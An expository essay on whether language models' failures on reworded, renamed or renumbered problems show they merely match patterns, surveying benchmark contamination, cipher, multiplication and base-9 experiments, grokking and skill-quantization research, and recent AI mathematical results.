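# Language models on rephrased problems, and what their robustness says about AI discovery

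## What the question is, and what counts as the same problem

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large collection of writing. People use such models to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers have found that a model may solve a problem but fail when someone changes its wording, names or numbers. They disagree about what these failures reveal, and the disagreement has sharpened since similar systems began to settle open questions in mathematics.

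In October 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, on altered school arithmetic problems. Scores varied even when only the names were changed, and fell more clearly when the numbers were changed. But less than two years later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its newer models had disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

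The models of 2026 differ from those of 2024 but belong to the same line of development. Few people would expect a pupil who gets a problem wrong when a name in it is changed to go on to prove theorems in number theory.

### How the models learn, and how researchers test them

In the first stage of training, developers feed the model text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", which may be only a piece of a word). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that word more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(next word | the words before it) over the whole collection of text. Developers don't write in a rule for subtraction. The model learns whatever arithmetic it can do after this stage because arithmetic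 helps to predict text that contains calculations.

Most recent models then go through a further stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers set tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving mathematical problems or writing code. The model attempts them, and training makes the kind of output that reached a right answer more likely. The model therefore learns from its own successes as well as from what people have written. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely in this way, to write out long intermediate work before it answers. The 2024 tests included an early reasoning model, o1-preview, but most of the other models tested were not of this type.

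To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The 2024 tests were based on GSM8K, a benchmark of over 8,000 school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Anybody can download GSM8K, so its problems or their solutions may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92 per cent in an exam, one by working through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Telling these cases apart is even harder with language models because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), companies often do not disclose where their training data come from.

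Some benchmark designers respond by keeping part of the test private, which stops the exact questions from leaking. But Angulo and colleagues point out that a new question may follow an old template. A model trained on thousands of problems about shopping and change may answer another one without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Testers can probe for this by altering the problems. Angulo and colleagues ask them to choose the alterations before scoring anything and to report results on both the original and the altered problems. Even then, they treat a larger-than-chance gap between the two sets of results as evidence rather than proof.

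### One problem in five altered forms

Here is a problem like those in GSM8K: *Nadia bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls. She sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?* The solver multiplies 4 by 12, subtracts 30 and gets 18. This section distinguishes five kinds of change to such a problem.

| Kind of change | The altered problem | Right answer | What the change leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Out of Nadia's oven come 4 trays, each with 12 rolls on it. Customers buy 30 rolls. What number of rolls remains? | 18 | Meaning, numbers, method and answer |
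| Renaming | Tomasz bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls. He sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 | Everything except the name and its pronoun |
| Renumbering | Nadia bakes 7 trays of 16 rolls. She sells 85 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 27 | The method |
| Irrelevant clause | Nadia bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls. Five of the rolls are a little darker than the rest. She sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 | The method and the answer |
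| Changed method | Nadia bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls. She sells them only in bags of 5, and sells as many full bags as she can. How many rolls are left? | 3 | The story and much of the wording |

Someone who understands the original problem should solve the reworded and renamed versions the same way. With new numbers, the same two steps give a new answer. The darker rolls are still rolls, so the solver should ignore the extra sentence about them. The version with bags needs a different calculation. 48 rolls fill nine bags of 5 with 3 left over, but a solver who still subtracts whatever number comes last will write 43.

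Robustness is how far accuracy holds when a problem changes in a way that should not matter. The problem about the bags does not test robustness in this sense, because the mistake there is to answer as if nothing had changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) makes a similar division. It lists "same answer" as the correct response to paraphrase, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant context, and "refuse / flag" as the correct response to a question that has no answer. If the sentence about the 30 rolls were missing, the best reply would be to ask how many Nadia sold.

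Only rewording and renaming should leave everything unchanged. Renumbering changes the arithmetic, and 7 × 16 is harder to work out than 4 × 12. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, which gives about 3.2 for Nadia's original rolls and about 4.0 for the renumbered version. They re-ran 20 of the models from the 2024 tests and found that the altered problems contained larger numbers on the whole. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and adjusting for the larger numbers explained half of those changes. A model that fails on a renumbered problem may choose the right steps but get the multiplication wrong.

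Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem leaves the answer unchanged, but the solver must now decide whether to use the clause. School problems seldom contain unnecessary information, so assuming that every sentence matters usually works. Making that assumption here is still an error, and an informative one, but the altered problem is more demanding than the original. Other edits simply lengthen the work. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, take a problem about the price of a phone call and add further price tiers and then a discount. At least part of the drop in accuracy on the longer versions is what one would expect of any solver.

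Even renaming the variables can make a problem harder. A person would also slow down if a problem called its radius "height". Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a demanding contest for university students, and replaced the variable names with long descriptions, unrelated nouns, misleading mathematical terms or random characters. To separate the effect of new names from the effect of new numbers, they also made a version of each problem that changed the numbers but kept the same line of solution. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell by at most 4.7 percentage points with renamed variables and by 12.9 with new numbers.

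"The same problem" can mean the same question with the same answer, which covers the reworded and renamed rolls, or a problem that can be solved by the same method, which also covers the renumbered rolls. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the broader meaning in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, where a training example duplicates a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test problem. This relation may hold in only one direction, since a general problem can cover a special case but not the reverse.

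By that definition, duplicates are common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, which are public, for duplicates of problems from two benchmarks. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a benchmark drawn from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs. This weakens the evidence from success as well as from failure, because a model that solves an altered problem may have been trained on a close variant of the altered version too.

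### What "gradually" and "novel" can mean

People who say that understanding comes gradually may mean that a model improves during a single training run, so that it can only repeat sums early on but may handle unfamiliar ones later. They may also mean that models improved from 2024 to 2026. Gains from one model to the next do not by themselves show what happens inside a training run, because developers may also have changed the training data or added problems with changed names and numbers to it.

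The remaining sense concerns how much a new problem differs from those a finished model has already seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen 3 questions of the GSM8K kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason to answer its next question, while the second may need little more than "muscle memory". People who think a model's understanding widens slowly and people who think it matches patterns can therefore both expect accuracy to fall gradually as problems become less familiar. They disagree about how far beyond familiar problems the model stays accurate, and why.

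Distance between problems is also hard to measure. Golsefid uses the share of the character sequence that an edit changes. By this measure, the reworded rolls problem is far from the original because almost no phrases are the same, while the version with bags of 5 is close to it, even though the few words about bags make the old method useless.

"Novel" also needs defining. A problem is new to the model if neither it nor a close equivalent was in the training data. Nadia's rolls may be new in this sense, but they would not interest mathematicians. A result is new to the literature if nobody had published it. The difference caused some embarrassment in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, recounts that mathematicians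 then pointed out that the model had reproduced existing solutions.

Lastly, a result may be new in method, to varying degrees. The geometry result of May 2026 was new to the literature but used existing tools. OpenAI describes these tools as well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, who had not expected them to apply to distances between points in the plane. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed problems that require "novel insight" among those that most experts agreed AI could not solve. How one reads that statement depends partly on whether one calls the geometry result a new method or a new use of old ones.

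### From a changed name to a claim about discovery

The disputed argument starts from the premise that a model's accuracy depends on wording, names or other details that should not matter. It concludes that the model does not understand the problem but matches it to patterns from its training data, and therefore cannot discover anything, because a discovery is by definition not among those patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues go from sensitivity to lack of understanding when they hypothesize that the models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They make no claim about discovery, but they define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and others need to add little to conclude that the models cannot make discoveries.

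People respond to this chain of reasoning in three ways. Those who hold the pattern-matching view accept every step. Gradualists reject the step from sensitivity to a plain lack of understanding, because they think understanding forms by degrees and grows more robust as it does. Those who think discovery comes from trying and checking consider the last step the weakest. In their view, discovery depends on whether a system can produce enough varied attempts and has a checker, such as a proof assistant or a test program, to tell the right ones from the wrong.

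## The view that models match patterns and so cannot discover

According to the pattern-matching view, a language model has stored a vast number of patterns, and it succeeds on problems that resemble them and fails on those that don't. To conclude from this that models cannot make discoveries requires four premises.

1. A model's accuracy depends on how often a task, its parts or its answer appear in ordinary text, even when this has no bearing on what the right answer is. (Empirical.)
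2. The best explanation is that the model recalls and joins patterns from its training data and does not apply a general procedure. (Empirical, but an inference from premise 1, which other explanations might also fit.)
3. More text, larger models and longer written reasoning add to the stock of patterns without changing this way of working. (Empirical, and largely a prediction about future models.)
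4. A discovery is not among the patterns in the training data, and no joining of those patterns will produce it. (Partly a definition of "discovery".)

If all four premises hold, a language model cannot discover anything. Premise 4 can be challenged without any experiment, because the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 combined known tools and was still new to the literature.

The researchers whose experiments support premises 1 and 2 mostly claim nothing beyond them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *Math is hard* (2023), arguing in its subtitle that models don't truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on". He was discussing a model that still made mistakes after being trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that being right 70 per cent of the time would be excellent for basketball free throws, but that 47,323 × 19,223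 is always 909,690,029.

Some of the evidence for premise 1 comes from altered school problems, such as those of Mirzadeh and colleagues and the Alice in Wonderland benchmark. *Absurd World* (2026) reports that strong models broke down on these problems when only the numbers changed. Three other experiments, all from 2023, provide more evidence about the mechanism.

### Answers that are unlikely sentences

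McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer was an improbable piece of text. They then looked for tasks in which probability should make no difference.

One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode a message, one moves each letter back the same number of places, so a person who can do it for one shift can do it for another. But some shifts are much more common online than others. Internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the usual textbook example. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had used and showed it a worked example.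 It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, and less than 3 per cent with each of the other shifts.

In a second experiment the shift stayed at 13 and only the hidden sentence varied. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13 per cent after the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order. It often erred by producing more plausible text. For example, it decoded a sentence about someone called Annathon writing to "our Copyright Users" as one about Annabeth and "our Prophetic Users".

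Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

*P*(answer | coded message) ∝ *P*(coded message | answer) × *P*(answer)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, since only one sentence fits the code. A model that has learned the code imperfectly leaves some probability on wrong sentences, so the second factor also affects its answer. Suppose the first factor is three times as large for the correct sentence as for a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in ordinary text. The product is then larger for the wrong sentence, by 10 to 3. McCoy and colleagues say only that a model's errors should look as if it computed these two factors separately, not that it does so.

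A comparison of sorting tasks makes it harder to attribute the results to difficulty. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, where "ascending" and "descending" are about equally common, it scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

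This is good evidence for premise 1, but McCoy and colleagues explicitly decline to draw the conclusion critics often draw from it. They claim that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do the harder ones, which is why they mostly used plain prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work.

Those results are from GPT-4 in mid-2023. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76 per cent of the time, but from the second letters only 3 per cent; o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. Part of the gap returned when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with the letter *i*. The effect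 of the answer's probability was more persistent. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy still fell from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model without that kind of training, got at most 36 per cent of messages exactly right when the shift was 12. In one example, it decoded a message correctly after writing out every letter's replacement, but failed to encode one when it skipped that step. Writing out the steps therefore seems to help a good deal. It is an open question how much of o1-preview's 45-point gap remains in the models of 2026.

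### Fragments of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents calculations as graphs, with a node for each intermediate value and arrows showing which values it depends on. To multiply 49 by 7 on paper, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. In the graph of this calculation, the node "34" and everything that leads to it form a fragment that may also appear in other multiplications.

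Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Continuing one training run long after progress on familiar sizes had stopped, at a cost of $50,000, did not help. The new problems the model answered correctly involved partial calculations that had appeared much more often in its training data than those in the problems it got wrong. They describe the model as joining up pieces of calculations it has seen, which they call subgraph matching.

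On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers followed at least one error in the steps. Shortcuts make this possible. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can often get both right without doing the whole calculation. The middle digits need the whole calculation, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models have particular trouble with them.

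However, a model that was slowly learning a real procedure might also make fewer mistakes on the steps it had practised most, so the correlation fits both explanations. Dziri and colleagues say only that pattern matching "may be the cause". The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence of pattern matching, at least in GPT-3.

The best-known figure cited for this view is now out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right. By July 2026, most models solved more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without writing down any reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), although the leading models still could not handle five digits under that restriction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50 per cent up to eight digits and that every model it tested failed at fifteen.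 Models could still add large numbers, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying them. Reasoning models can also need many tokens to succeed. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

The limit has moved but not disappeared, and it seems to depend on the amount of work a problem requires. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) predicts accuracy well from the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. By that measure, 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16 and 4,321 × 3,214 scores 64. A solver that follows the correct procedure but occasionally makes a mistake would also do worse on the second problem.

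Dziri and colleagues also make an argument about slips. If each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 1 per cent for 500. Slightly better models only delay this decline, which gives premise 3 some mathematical support.

The calculation assumes that the solver seldom recovers from a mistake. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered a solver that checks each step and retries only the step that failed. In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the solver may try each step up to 12 times. If only one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, the whole task succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. The errors that matter are then those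 the check misses, and more retries do not reduce their rate. So the argument from accumulating errors applies much less to a model with a reliable way of catching mistakes than to one that writes straight through to the end. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommended adding methods that let a model improve its first attempt.

### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) kept the general procedure of a task but changed one of its usual assumptions. For example, 27 + 14 is 41 in base 10 but 42 in base 9, because 7 + 4 is one nine, which is carried, and two left over. A solver who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten, but one who has memorised base-10 sums will answer 41.

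The researchers built 11 tasks of this kind and tested four models. They also added easier control questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, to check that the models understood the instructions. GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of those correctly. When prompted to think step by step, it scored as follows on five of the main tasks.

| Task | Usual version | Accuracy | Changed version | Accuracy |
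|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | 98.2% | Base 9 | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists count from 0 | 73.5% | Lists count from 1 | 24.8% |
| Saying whether a chess opening is legal (guessing gives 50%) | Normal starting position | 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Normal rules | 100% | One rule inverted | 61.0% |
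| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | 98.8% | Premises contradict it | 82.7% |

Familiarity mattered more than closeness to base 10. GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent in base 8 and 74.0 per cent in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 38.6 per cent in base 9 and 56.5 per cent in base 11. The gap between bases 10 and 9 widened with longer numbers. With four digits, accuracy was 83.4 per cent in base 10 and 14.6 per cent in base 9.

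Other figures in the same study fit the pattern-matching view less well. Sixteen solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 88.4 per cent in base 9 and to 99.9 per cent in base 8, the same as in base 10. Sixteen examples can hardly supply a whole table of sums, so the model must have adapted something it already had. Models that did better on the usual versions of the tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. They also concede that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, since its sums have more digits on average.

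Later training did not remove the effect everywhere. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took small models trained with reinforcement learning and tested them on problems whose premises contradicted what they had learned. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and that of one with 3 billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Both are far smaller than the models that produced the mathematics of 2026. Liu and colleagues tested eight newer reasoning models with downloadable weights on arithmetic in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts per problem. They found that similar accuracy on the first attempt could go with very different coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Most of the 2023 experiments report scores from a single attempt, which may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can solve.

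### Chollet on skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet gives the view a more general basis. He separates skill, which is competence at familiar tasks, from intelligence, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. With enough training data, a system can reach almost any level of skill, so a high score means little unless one knows how much training produced it. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he created the ARC puzzles, each of which has its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples.

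In August 2024 Chollet's position was close to premise 3. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises a talk in which Chollet argued that language models could not grow into general intelligence and that their apparent progress on weak points came from superficial, brittle fixes. Then a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the puzzles. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in January 2025, Chollet wrote that passing the test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", something beyond memorised skill, but gave little indication of how much.

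By the end of 2025, the criticism had narrowed to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. In the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet writes, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." He accepts that systems which adapt while they work on a problem are a real advance, and asks how efficiently they explore and learn compared with people. In March 2026, QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* similarly presented the third ARC test as a measure of reasoning through new problems instead of recalling patterns.

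This claim is considerably weaker than saying that models cannot discover. Inefficiency makes a discovery expensive, but a company that can pay for enough computing may still make it.

### Who still holds the view

People once summed up the pattern-matching view with the phrase "stochastic parrots", a 2021 term for systems that string words together by probability. On 20 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used it as a joke in the title of a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then added a note for readers who had taken it as an insult to the models.

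Marcus remains the best-known critic, but now defends a narrower position. After OpenAI's release of October 2026, Marcus (2026) allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a step towards general intelligence. But Marcus wrote that it might instead be a clever use of artificial training data and the proof assistant Lean, with no value outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't generalise to much besides chess.

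The essay wrongly gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The essay's point about generality does not depend on the length, but it is a different claim from the old one. Marcus now doubts that the method will work where nobody can check the answers, and he doubts that Claude could have found the proof alone. Neither doubt implies that a language model contributes only patterns it has already seen, because when Lean rejects a faulty step, something still has to propose a better one.

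Other sceptics object on different grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs do not. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and it would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a person. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was impressed by OpenAI's ten results but did not think the models surpassed all people at every part of mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if they did, their speed would already have produced far more results. He wrote this in August, and OpenAI released hundreds more results in October.

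The claim that models cannot discover becomes true by definition if its defenders say that all these proofs merely join known patterns and so are not discoveries. The claim is then no longer a reason to expect any particular theorem to be out of reach.

### People also do worse on unfamiliar versions

Most people would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes. Chess players misjudge positions when someone rearranges the pieces. People still make discoveries, so doing worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem can't by itself show that a solver can't discover.

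Wu and colleagues answer by distinguishing competence from performance. A person in a hurry may get base-9 arithmetic wrong, but Wu and colleagues expect that the same person would get it right with enough time to think and revise, because people can apply a general idea under new conditions. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test any people. They also concede that their set-up may not have given the models the equivalent of enough time. Dziri and colleagues make the related point that people who have learned the basic rules of multiplication can solve three-digit problems. But people normally do so on paper, and few could match what the models of 2026 do without writing anything down.

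Another answer is that people are the wrong standard for judging models. McCoy and colleagues treat a language model as a distinct kind of system whose weaknesses follow from its training. A model can find one shift cipher easy and the next almost impossible because the first is more common on internet forums, which doesn't happen with people. On this view, the cause of a drop in accuracy matters more than its size.

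On acronyms made from second letters, o1-preview did what Wu and colleagues expect of a person. It used far more tokens than on the familiar version and got nearly every acronym right. On ciphers that hid unlikely sentences, it also used more tokens, but it still got more than half of the least likely sentences wrong.

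## The view that models come to understand gradually

GPT-4 decoded common ciphers but failed on rare ones. People who hold this view think it had learned general rules for some parts of the task and only memorised others. They expect rules to replace more of the memorised answers as models get larger and train for longer on more varied data. They see understanding as a matter of degree, so a model may understand one kind of problem long before another.

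### Why prediction might require general rules

The main argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a computer can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ *p* bits. Pretraining lowers this quantity, so it also shortens the compressed version of the training text. But anyone who wants to recover the text needs the model too, so the full length is:

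bits to describe the model + bits to describe the text, given the model

In addition modulo 113, for example, totals start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. There are 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A short program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary might take 300 bits. If the text contains only ten of the sums, storing their answers takes 68 bits, which is less than the program. Beyond about 44 sums, the program takes fewer bits than the stored answers, and it also answers sums that never appeared in the text.

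Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to text in general in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." He argued that what people write depends on their thoughts and feelings, so a model that predicts their writing well must have learned something about these. He thought such a model might even surpass people, because one could ask it what an exceptionally insightful person would do and it could extrapolate from data about ordinary people. The Decoder describes a talk in which he gave the example of an OpenAI network that was trained only to predict the next pixel in images and learned features that were also useful for classifying them.

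Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, makes a similar argument. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that a large language model has about a trillion connections, roughly 1 per cent as many as a human brain, but thousands of times more experience than a person. It has to fit a lot of information into few connections, and it can do so by storing what different things have in common. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both speed themselves up, because a hotter heap produces heat faster and more neutrons produce more neutrons. Hinton thinks the model stores both as chain reactions and that creativity comes from such analogies. In 2025 he still argued that language models understand language and don't just regurgitate it (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise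 and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

One good answer doesn't show how GPT-4 produced it, since the same comparison may appear in its training data. Another of Hinton's examples is easier to analyse. He trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half of the labels wrong, and its error rate still fell to 5 per cent or less. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, half the pictures of a 3 are labelled "3" and only about 6 per cent are given any particular wrong label. The best simple rule for predicting the labels is then to call each of these pictures a 3, and a network that learns to identify digits this way is more accurate than its training data.

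However, pretraining directly rewards only better prediction, not a model that can be described briefly. A network with spare capacity can keep its memorised answers, and only experiments can show whether rules replace them.

### How a small network learned to add

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. In one table, each entry was the result of dividing one number by another modulo 97, and the network trained on half of the entries. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The paper calls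 this late improvement grokking.

With more data, accuracy on the training entries and on the missing ones tended to rise together. The delay between the two grew quickly as the training data shrank. The network never learned to fill in some tables, such as the one for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where it only memorised its examples even when it had 95 per cent of the table and the full training time.

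Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113 and then worked out how it calculates the answers. For 100 + 50, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The network places the 113 numbers evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. This puts 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees.
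2. It adds the two angles by means of identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The result is 477.9 degrees, which is the same position as 117.9 degrees.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle between *c* and that position. The cosine is largest for 37, which lies at 117.9 degrees, and 150 − 113 is indeed 37.
4. It does this on several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the results. On the circle described here, 36 and 38 score 0.998, almost as much as the 1 for the right answer. The network actually used five other circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

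To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the calculation. The network did considerably worse when they removed any one of the five circles, and slightly better when they removed everything except the five circles.

They could then track the circles through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples without using the circles. From 1,400 to 9,400, removing the circles hurt its performance on those examples more and more, which shows that it increasingly relied on them. Accuracy on new sums was still poor because the memorised answers interfered, and it jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost those answers. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised table did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.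 The penalty corresponds roughly to the first term in the compression formula, the length of the model's description.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets this as a change from memorisation to principled understanding. The principle can take different forms, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers who changed the training settings got a different mechanism for the same task.

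The long delay seems incidental. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, removed it on arithmetic, and traced it largely to the size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which few people would say involves understanding. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) is more relevant to language models, which are trained on much of their text only once or a few times. Its networks were trained on each example once, so they could not memorise them, yet useful internal features still built up slowly before performance suddenly improved.

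These experiments show that training can replace stored answers with a rule, and that the rule can form before it shows in test scores. They provide less evidence about how widely the rule applies, because the new sums used the same 113 symbols as the old ones and the network could not represent a larger number. In experiments by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-3's multiplication did not extend to larger numbers either.

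### Many small skills, each learned abruptly

A language model has to learn far more than one rule. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that its knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the chance that a piece of text requires skill number *k* is

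*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

then, after the model has learned *n* skills, the part of its prediction error that it can still remove is proportional to *n*^−α.

With α = 1, the most common skill is relevant to 61 per cent of the text, the tenth to 0.6 per cent and the hundredth to 0.006 per cent. A model with ten skills still has about 6 per cent of the removable error, and one with a hundred has about 0.6 per cent. If learning a skill takes 100 relevant examples, the model learns the tenth skill after about 16,000 examples and the hundredth after about 1.6 million. It learns each skill abruptly, but the total error falls smoothly because each skill contributes so little.

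Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to tell whether certain digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less closely. As models grew, their predictions of most words improved at several sizes rather than in one jump, perhaps because most words depend on many skills. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. The researchers concede that learning may be smooth. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually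 underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps.

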